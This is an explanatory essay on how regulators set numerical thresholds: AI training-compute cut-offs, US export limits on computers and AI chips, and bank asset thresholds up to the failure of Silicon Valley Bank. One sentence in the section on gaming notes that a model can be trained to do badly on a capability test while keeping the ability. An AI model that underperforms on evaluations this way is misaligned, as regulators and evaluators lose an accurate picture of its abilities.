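# How regulators set thresholds for AI, and how thresholds fail

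## What a regulatory threshold is and how one is chosen

A regulatory threshold is a cut-off on some measured quantity, above which the law imposes extra duties. Such cut-offs are common. In the United States, employers with ten workers or fewer need not keep certain injury records, and children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead. In the European Union, an online platform with 45 million monthly users must assess the risks it poses to society. Since 2023, governments have also set thresholds for artificial intelligence, usually based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The best-known are the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations and the United States' threshold of 10^26.

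A threshold turns a question of degree into a yes-or-no question. A model trained with just over 10^25 operations is hardly more dangerous than one trained with just under, yet only the developer of the larger model has the duties attached to the threshold. Legislators accept this crudeness because a number is easy to apply. But the number is usually chosen on poor evidence, and the technology keeps changing afterwards.

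### The parts of a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as a "simple decision rule". The rule compares a quantity with a fixed value, and whoever exceeds the value comes under more scrutiny. That definition has three parts: a metric (the quantity), a value, and a duty. A working threshold also needs somebody to measure the quantity and a procedure for changing the value.

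The metric is the hardest choice in setting a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues sort the candidate metrics for AI into four classes, which describe the developer, the cost of the model, the model itself and its effect on the world.

| Class of metric | Example for AI | Example from another field | When the figure is first available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Injury records, for employers with more than 10 workers | Before any model exists |
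| Cost | Computation used in training | Air-quality permits, for plants emitting 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | As an estimate, before training |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Lead content of children's products | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Monthly users of an online platform | After release |

They advise starting from the purpose of the law. If legislators want to spare start-ups, they can count employees or revenue. If they fear that a model will help criminals break into computers, they should test whether it can. But the metrics most closely tied to the harm become available last. For example, a regulator can't require a developer to guard its data carefully during training based on a user count that is only available a year later. Using test scores also requires agreement about which tests to trust, and there is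 little agreement on that for AI.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against the usual company-level measures. A headcount rule, for example, could miss DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built influential models with a small staff, yet cover large firms that do little AI work. They find measures of tested risk and real-world impact promising but not yet practical. They would therefore accept cost, in particular computation, as an easy first screen, but never as the only test.

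AI developers nearly always do the measuring themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the rules of three jurisdictions and finds that all three rely on figures companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Bommasani and colleagues note that an earlier New York rule on AI let companies decide whether it applied to them, and very few complied. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, are more hopeful about computation. Firms that rent out computing hardware can see how much of it a customer uses without looking at the customer's model or data, so they could confirm a developer's figure. This gives computation an advantage over test scores, though such checks are still mostly proposals.

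### Counting computation

A computer trains a model by doing simple arithmetic. Each step, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these steps, which is so large that people write it as a power of ten. The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and a threshold of 10^26 is ten times as high as one of 10^25.

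FLOP is a count of operations, while a computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article written for lawyers, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running at full speed for a week, one A100 completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, a thousand of them would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations. Real training runs use only part of the hardware's capacity, so the actual number of chips would be higher.

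There are two common ways to estimate the total. The European Commission (2025) explains both in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A developer can work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Or it can work from the design of the model, using a rule of thumb:

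training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. The 6 is approximately how many arithmetic operations training takes per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

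A recent model shows both the use of this formula and its traps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from DeepSeek, describes a model called DeepSeek-V4-Pro that trained on 33 trillion tokens. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design in which only a part of the model works on any given token. The active part has 49 billion parameters. The calculation is therefore

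6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24

which is 3% short of 10^25. Somebody who put in all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would get about 3 × 10^26, over thirty times as much, and would place the model above the American number as well as the European one. The Commission limits the shortcut to "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. For other designs a developer has to count the operations actually performed.

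The figure of 9.7 × 10^24 also covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. DeepSeek then trained the model further to improve its skills in areas such as mathematics and coding. If this later training used slightly more than 3% as much computation as pre-training, the total passes 10^25. Whether a model crosses the threshold can therefore depend on which stages are counted, and experts disagree about that. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Later stages usually added about 1% in 2024, and Heim and Koessler argued that measuring every small retraining would be a nuisance for little gain. EU law counts everything that goes into improving the model before release. The EU approach now works better, because later training has since become a much more important source of capability.

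Even a careful count is approximate, and the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may really have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold of 10^25.

### Where to put the line

A threshold can be over-inclusive, catching models that do not warrant the duties, or under-inclusive, missing models that do. Lowering the threshold increases over-inclusion, and raising it increases under-inclusion. No value avoids both errors when the metric is imperfect, and training compute is a very imperfect measure of danger. Heim and Koessler describe how more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, which tends to make the model more capable, which tends to make it riskier. Each of these relationships is loose, so the overall relationship between compute and risk is even looser.

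The choice of value then comes down to the price of each mistake. Take the simplest case. A duty costs D to comply with and prevents a harm completely. The harm would cost H, and a given model has probability p of causing it. Imposing the duty costs D for certain, while leaving the model alone costs p × H on average. The duty is worth imposing when

p × H > D, which is the same as p > D / H.

Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same answer. Regulating a harmless model wastes D. Failing to regulate a harmful one causes a net loss of H − D, since society suffers the harm but saves the cost of compliance. Weighting each loss by its probability shows that regulation is better when p × (H − D) > (1 − p) × D, which simplifies to p × H > D. If the probability of harm rises steadily with the metric, the threshold belongs at the one point where p equals D / H.

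All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the harm would cost $10 billion, and its probability rises tenfold with each tenfold increase in training compute. A heavy duty, such as months of outside testing before release, costs $100 million. A light duty, such as notifying the government and handing over test results, costs $1 million.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Heavy duty worth it? | Light duty worth it? |
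|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.001% | $100,000 | No | No |
| 10^24 | 0.01% | $1 million | No | Breaks even |
| 10^25 | 0.1% | $10 million | No | Yes |
| 10^26 | 1% | $100 million | Breaks even | Yes |
| 10^27 | 10% | $1 billion | Yes | Yes |

The heavy duty should start at 10^26 and the light one at 10^24. This overstates the light duty's benefit, because a notification prevents harm only if someone acts on it. If the light duty averted only a tenth of the expected harm, its break-even point would rise to 10^25, still a tenth of the heavy duty's. The cut-off should be lower for duties that cost less relative to the protection they give.

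Even at the ideal cut-off for the heavy duty, 99 of every 100 models near the cut-off would have done no harm. A company that complains about bearing duties for a harmless model may be right about its model, even if the threshold is in the best place.

Nobody knows p for real AI models, and estimates of H are not much better. Heim and Koessler say that regulators impose these duties because models might be dangerous, without being sure that they are. In practice, legislators have chosen thresholds by looking at which models exist. They can set a threshold above every current model to catch only the next generation, among the most advanced models, or below them as a margin of safety. In mid-2024, the American threshold was above every current model and the European one was among the most advanced. Choosing this way is understandable, but it ties the threshold to the state of the industry at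 the time of drafting.

### Closer scrutiny and outright bans

Some thresholds set a ban, while others only start a regulatory process. A toy that exceeds the lead limit for children's products is illegal, whereas a platform that reaches 45 million users comes under stricter EU rules. Most thresholds in AI law are of the second kind. Heim and Koessler call compute an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination, which then determines the safeguards the developer needs. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer only has to complete some paperwork and an evaluation, but a model below the threshold may never be examined. This is a good reason to set a filter low, and to be more wary of using a crude metric for a ban, where no second stage exists to correct mistakes.

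Proposals for international treaties on AI show the same pattern. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which name figures for training compute. It distinguishes "strict" thresholds, above which training is forbidden, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Three of the proposals have both kinds, and all three put the regulated threshold exactly a hundred times lower than the strict one. (The invented table above deliberately puts licensing below the ban too, but the matching hundredfold gap is a coincidence.) The strict thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference. Training compute is easy to measure, but measuring it doesn't show the level at which training becomes dangerous.

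### Fixed numbers and flexible standards

Lawyers have long argued about whether to write laws as precise rules, such as a speed limit, or as general standards, such as an order to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, a much-cited economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) explained that lawmakers work out the content of a rule before people act, while a judge or regulator works out the content of a standard afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to obey and enforce, because everyone involved has to interpret them in their own case. Rules are also easier to follow because people can look up what they require. A rule is the better choice when the same situation comes up often, since the lawmaker does the work once and everyone else reuses it.

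By that last test, advanced AI is poorly suited to a rule, because a small number of companies build the leading models and each generation differs from the one before. But developers need to know what the law requires of them before they start training, when they can still secure their systems and plan their tests. And if the harm is a catastrophe, a court that settles the meaning of a standard afterwards is too late to prevent it. This need for clarity in advance seems to matter more, and it explains why legislators keep choosing numerical thresholds.

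EU law contains both a standard and a number. The standard covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It can stay in the statute for decades because the most advanced models of any year will meet it, but it leaves developers unsure whether a good but second-best model qualifies. Developers can quickly check a model against the number, although the number goes out of date.

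How fast it does so depends partly on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds that better methods have the same effect as doubling the computing budget about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 after about two and a half years. If nothing else changed, the heavy duty in the invented example would have to start one row higher in the table. But other changes may be reasons to raise the threshold. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or society may get better at defending itself. Falling hardware prices also allow small firms and universities to cross a fixed threshold, which is an argument for raising it. The threshold will need to change, but nobody can say in advance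 whether it should go up or down.

Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. A single number misclassifies many models because it is simple, and legislators could instead write a more complex rule in advance. Most AI laws compromise by adding some complexity to the number, some room for later judgement, or both.

The most common compromise is a fixed number that a regulator has the power to amend. The EU gives this power to the Commission, and the 2023 US executive order gave it to the Secretary of Commerce. This arrangement works if the regulator acts in time. Indexation avoids that condition by adjusting the number automatically. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold tied to the largest model trained so far, or set at a tenth of it. Such a threshold would always keep pace with the frontier, but it would also free last year's models from their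 regulatory duties even though they had become no safer.

A rebuttable presumption, which EU law uses, also makes a threshold less rigid, because the developer may try to disprove the legal conclusion that follows from crossing it. This helps only with over-inclusion, since developers below the threshold have nothing to disprove. Designation addresses under-inclusion by letting a regulator impose the duties on a named model even if it falls below the threshold, but this sacrifices some of the predictability that made a numerical threshold attractive. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest letting technically expert regulators grant exemptions quickly, and they admit that some errors will remain regardless.

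Legislators can also combine metrics. A rule that applies only to models with both high compute and many users covers fewer harmless models than a rule that applies to models with either, but it also misses more of the dangerous ones. Brundage and colleagues lean towards the second kind of rule, with separate thresholds for general ability and for particular dangers, because a specialised model could be dangerous in its one field and mediocre at everything else.

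None of this helps if the metric is out of date. Brundage and colleagues use pre-training compute as their example of a proxy that went wrong. Developers now get much of their improvement from later training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question. *Beyond Training (2026)* reviews the existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses to answer questions. Changing 10^25 to another power of ten would not fix that, so Bommasani and colleagues want the law to let regulators replace the metric as well as the value.

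### How people respond to the number

Once duties depend on a metric, the people being regulated have a reason to change its value. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone uses it for control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this idea, known as Goodhart's law, its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026).

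Goodhart's law covers several problems. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four listed by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and each has a counterpart in compute thresholds. Compute never matches risk exactly, so some large models are harmless. The link between compute and risk may break at extremes that nobody has yet observed. Compute may not cause the risk, in which case reducing compute would leave the risk unchanged. People may also game the threshold.

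How bad this gets depends on how far the proxy can diverge from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a version of this claim for the case where someone maximises a metric. In the weak form of the law, pushing the metric further does nothing for the true goal, and in the strong form it does damage. Which form applies depends on how common very large gaps between metric and goal are. The proof applies to legal thresholds only by analogy, but the analogy suggests that a threshold loses some of its use when a few developers dodge it and does harm when it drives developers towards methods that regulators cannot see.

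The most visible form of gaming is bunching, in which regulated parties gather just below a cut-off. It happens because the full cost of the duties applies as soon as a party crosses the cut-off. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.05 × 10^25 operations, and complying with the duties that apply above 10^25 would cost $10 million. The developer can avoid the whole cost by cutting the run by about 5%, and it will do so unless that last 5% of computation is worth more than $10 million to it. A developer planning a run ten times as large would have to give up far too much computation to stay below the threshold, so it complies instead. As a result, few runs fall just above the threshold.

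Heim and Koessler count resistance to gaming among the strengths of compute, since a developer who uses less of it normally gets a weaker model. Test scores are easier to fake, because a developer can train a model to do badly on the test and keep the ability. The argument about compute holds for large cuts but is weaker near the threshold, because capability grows with multiples of compute and a model trained with 5% less is almost as good. A developer can also choose whichever compute estimate suits it within the permitted margin of error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 operations of pre-training would be consistent with gaming, but a single model below a threshold doesn't establish motive. Evidence of bunching would have to come from many models, with more of them just under the threshold than expected from the overall distribution of training compute.

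## Export limits on computers and AI chips

The United States has limited exports of fast computers since the Cold War, and these limits are the longest-running compute thresholds in law. They apply to the speed of hardware, in operations per second, while the AI thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 apply to the total operations in a training run. The export limits are meant to keep China, Russia and some other countries from using American computers for weapons design, code-breaking and, more recently, military AI. Exporters generally need a licence from the Commerce Department to export a product that exceeds the limit.

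### Scoring computers in MTOPS

In the 1990s, export limits on computers were set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated a machine's score from its design, without running any program. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the limits repeatedly. According to its 1998 review, *Export Controls*, a higher score meant greater raw speed but did not show how fast a machine would perform a particular task.

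Manufacturers supplied scores under the formula for GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). Intel's Pentium III always scored 2.33 times its clock speed in megahertz, so a 550 MHz chip scored 1,283 and a 733 MHz chip scored 1,710. Each additional 550 MHz processor in the same machine added about 1,100, so an eight-processor machine scored 8,983. Motorola's G4 scored 2,469 at only 400 MHz because it did more arithmetic per clock cycle.

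In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Buyers in first-tier countries, such as Japan and those in Western Europe, needed no licence, while buyers in Iran, Iraq and Libya, in the fourth tier, could get almost nothing. The table shows the limits for the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. Its first two rows predate the tiers and show the score at which a machine counted as a supercomputer. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised that score from 195.

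| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in eight years, doubling about every ten months. It rose faster than individual chips improved because officials based it on machines with four processors, then eight, then 32.

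### Desktop computers cross the limit

The January 1996 limits lasted three and a half years, and ordinary products caught up with them. By October 1999 two desktop processors, the G4 and AMD's Athlon, each scored above 2,000. Apple ran advertisements joking that the government had classified its G4 Power Mac as a weapon. The Pentium III desktops then on sale scored about 1,300, according to the Arms Control Association, and Intel expected to release chips scoring above 5,000 the next year.

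A Chinese university could buy a G4 without a licence, because the civilian limit was 7,000 MTOPS. But a 1997 law required the exporter to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If a reviewing department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 computers for export to these countries, and only 141 required a licence. The notification threshold was heavily over-inclusive even for a first screen, since officials handled 29 computers for each one that raised enough concern to need a licence.

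The same law made the limit slow to change. The President had to send Congress a justification for any new notification level, which took effect only 180 days later, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). Motorola expected the G4's score to rise from 2,469 to 4,630 in nine months. The waiting period gave Congress time to stop a careless change, but it also meant each new limit was partly out of date when it took effect.

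Officials had also stopped basing the limit on danger. The President's report of July 1999 concluded that there is no performance level below which a computer is useless for significant military work. The administration instead based the limit on which machines were too widely available to control. In August 2000, for example, it expected eight-processor computers scoring 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, so it set the limit at 28,000. This is a sensible way to avoid unenforceable rules, but it does not show what a buyer could do with a machine just below the limit. Researchers working for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The President's justification covered 22 of them, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), and did not assess how any of them would affect national security.

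Forecasts of availability could be wrong too. The administration justified raising the limit to 190,000 in January 2002 by saying that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO checked with all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server in May 2002. Within three years, a limit that had covered desktop computers had risen enough to exempt servers that hardly any company sold. The Commerce Department had relied on information from the industry, which wanted a higher limit.

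### Clusters and the end of MTOPS

In a 2000 review, GAO called the whole system "ineffective", mainly because buyers could link many small computers into a cluster. Clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time, and none of the individual machines needed a licence. One computing centre in India, which the US government had blacklisted over weapons concerns, advertised its own cluster design.

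Government and industry experts also told GAO that MTOPS was a poor measure of a single machine's performance. The score depended heavily on clock speed and left out how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. Specialists meeting in December 1997 had found that actual performance differed from the calculated score by up to a factor of two. A better formula could correct this, but it could not prevent people from buying many small computers.

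The departments disagreed about how much clusters mattered. State Department officials thought clusters made the limit pointless. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer, and staff at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters are harder to run than to build. Each view is right for some kinds of work, because a cluster does well on a problem that splits into independent pieces and badly on one where the pieces must constantly exchange data. The limit probably still denied buyers some capability in 2000, though much less than one would expect from the number.

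GAO listed a dozen alternatives. One was to count processors, but experts could not agree on how to define a processor. Another was to use a standard speed test, but industry representatives warned that designers would find ways around any test the government chose. A third was to tie the limit to the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers, which would have removed the need for constant revisions. Only machines fast enough to join the list would have needed a licence.

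The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a replacement formula in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American law. The new score, "adjusted peak performance", counts only arithmetic on long, 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need. It multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for other processors. The limit for third-tier countries became 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. A machine with non-vector processors could therefore reach 2.5 trillion operations a second before it needed a licence, and a vector machine only 0.83 trillion.

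The weights made the limit stricter for specialised supercomputers, which a buyer could not easily imitate with off-the-shelf parts. But a buyer could still link machines that each fell below the limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) also found, as earlier reviews had, that the justification for the new number did not fully meet the law's requirements.

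### The AI chip limits of 2022 and 2023

Adjusted peak performance is nearly blind to AI chips, because AI models train on short numbers, usually of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second but at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit ones. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, introduced a separate test for such chips. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both of these conditions:

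- its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, was 4,800 or more
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more

Multiplying by the number of bits puts chips that use different number formats on one scale. The bureau included interconnect speed, the second condition, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

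The limits applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid them by getting below one condition. Nvidia produced the A800, an A100 with its interconnect slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and then the H800, a similar version of the newer H100. Both kept the original chips' full computing speed for AI work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) dropped interconnect speed from the test, as the National Law Review reported, and kept the first condition under the name "total processing performance", or TPP. It also added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily quoted the bureau's explanation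 that chips below the 2022 limit were "still useful for training advanced AI".

For the A800, the calculation is

TPP = 312 × 16 = 4,992

performance density = 4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.04

Under the 2022 test, the chip's TPP of 4,992 was above the threshold of 4,800, but its interconnect speed of 400 was below the threshold of 600, so Nvidia could sell it. Under the 2023 test, either its TPP or its density is enough to require a licence. The table compares four of Nvidia's chips.

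| | A100 | A800 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Interconnect speed (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 400 | 400 | 900 |
| Area (square millimetres) | 826 | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.04 | 6.04 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Above the 2022 limit? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Above the 2023 limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

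The density limit addresses the old problem of clusters. Without it, a manufacturer could sell several small, fast chips that together do the work of one restricted chip. The law-firm alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* describes this workaround. To stay under the density limit, a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 must have an area of at least 811 square millimetres, close to the largest that standard equipment can print in one piece. The limit therefore forces slower chips to be large, which makes them expensive to produce.

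The 2023 rule also created a lower band, for which exporters need a licence or must at least notify the government in advance. It starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of 1.6 or more, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall outside this band as well. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2. The H20 is an especially clear case of bunching because Nvidia designed it after the thresholds were published.

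Another problem was that factories that make chips for other companies may not know how a customer's design will score. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) gave them "bright-line rules". A factory had to presume that an advanced processor was above the limit unless, for example, the designer was an approved company or the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Transistor count is a proxy for processing performance, which is itself a proxy for usefulness in AI. In a rare attempt to plan for a threshold becoming outdated, the rule scheduled increases to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without fast built-in memory.

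### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia cut the H20's computing speed but gave it faster memory than the H100. Memory speed matters when a model generates answers, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good for running finished models. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 test included memory speed.

In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or interconnect speed. The published thresholds had not changed. The government had notified the company directly, in effect designating a product that fell below them. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration reversed itself and promised licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Chinese authorities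 then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose TPP of about 15,800 is more than six times the H20's. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau's default had been to refuse licences for such chips, but it now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials apparently set the TPP limit just above a product they had decided to allow, much as they had set the 28,000-MTOPS limit just above the 26,000-MTOPS machines of 2001.

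The January 2026 rule has two features that the earlier limits lacked. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, so the government does not have to rely on the manufacturer's reported score. The exporter also may not ship more than half as much of a product to China as it ships to American customers. Limiting quantity addresses what a buyer can do with many chips, which a limit on individual chips cannot.

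### A limit on exporting trained models

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau also tried to control the export of trained models. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Weights are the values of a model's parameters, and anyone who copies them has the model. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open models, even above 10^26 operations, because restricting their export would achieve little. The effective limit would therefore have risen as open models improved, a form of indexation.

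The weights limit was part of a larger system of worldwide chip licensing, which industry and allied governments opposed. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau formally removed the weights limit in November 2026 without ever having applied it. That June, however, the Commerce Department had used its export powers to make the American developer Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models.

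### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use restricted chips by renting time on them in another country. The bureau had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law-firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on November 19. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, which is typical for training, these chips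 would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for research and modest products, but hardly enough at one site to train a leading model.

The total covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is the first of these limits to add up computing power across machines in different places, and it came 26 years after GAO warned about clusters. It also encourages a new kind of bunching, because unconnected sites each have their own allowance. The law firm was already advising operators with several sites to check whether those sites count as linked, and to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers.

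These were the main numerical limits in late 2026:

| Subject of the limit | Value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips | TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 | Licence for China and certain other countries |
| Less powerful data-centre chips | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Licence or advance notice |
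| Chips shipped from the US to China | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Case-by-case review in place of presumed refusal |
| Data centres serving Chinese companies | Combined TPP above 12 million | Licence |

### The effect on Chinese developers

Chinese developers have said that the limits hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Prices also suggest a shortage. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported in November that Chinese buyers were running short of both rented chips and versions designed to comply with the limits, and that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed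 or cancelled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If that count is right, Chinese customers had been renting a lot of computing power.

The H800 supports the argument that the limits mainly steered product design. DeepSeek, which became widely known in January 2025 for its reasoning model R1, built R1 on V3, a model it had trained on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers rewrote the software that moves data between chips to make up for the H800's slower interconnect. Nvidia also sold $4.6 billion of H20s, another chip designed around the limits, in the quarter when the government stopped the sales. Other buyers broke the law. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, which is around a million chips at about 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and the rest of the server.

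The steering argument is strongest for the first year. From October 2022 until the new test took effect in November 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, which matched the H100's speed for AI work, and they could keep using those chips afterwards. The 2023 rule hurt them more, because the H20 had only 15% of that speed. Buyers then had to smuggle chips, rent them abroad or use more of them for the same work, all of which took money and time. The later limits very likely slowed Chinese developers, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. High prices alone don't show how much, since developers everywhere have been short of chips. The effect of the rental limit will take longer to appear, because data centres that already served Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

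## Bank size limits and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

US banking law sets many of its thresholds in total assets, the value of everything a bank owns, which is mostly loans and securities. Like training compute, total assets are an easily checked proxy for a danger that is hard to measure, in this case the danger that one bank's failure will spread to others. The government rescued several large firms in the crisis of 2007 to 2009 because it feared this. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 partly to end such rescues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The $50 Billion Threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act*. The act imposed stricter rules on every bank with more than $50 billion in assets, and a smaller set of duties starting at $10 billion.

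Size is a reasonable first guide to the harm a bank's failure would cause, because a large bank usually owes more to other firms and has more customers who would lose access to their money. But size doesn't measure how a bank is funded, and a bank that relies on insured household deposits is much safer than one of the same size whose depositors could all withdraw their money in a day.

### From $50 billion to $250 billion

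In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatic coverage to $250 billion in assets. Banks with $50 billion to $100 billion became exempt. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank and a bank supervisor, could still apply most of the rules case by case to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion, as the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* explains. In 2019 the Fed used this discretion to sort large banks into four categories, based on assets and indicators such as short-term funding. Most banks with $100 billion to $250 billion went into Category IV, which has the lightest requirements.

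Silicon Valley Bank was in Category IV when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve later compared the bank's requirements with those it would have had under the earlier rules.

| Duty | Rules in March 2023 | Earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests run by the bank | None | Twice a year |
| Stress test run by the Fed | Every two years, from 2024 | Every year, from 2020 |
| Enough liquid assets for a 30-day crisis | Not yet required | Required in full |
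| Internal test of cash needs in a crisis | Every quarter | Every month |
| Deducting losses on bonds available for sale from capital | Optional | Required |
| Plan for winding up the parent company | None | About every two years |

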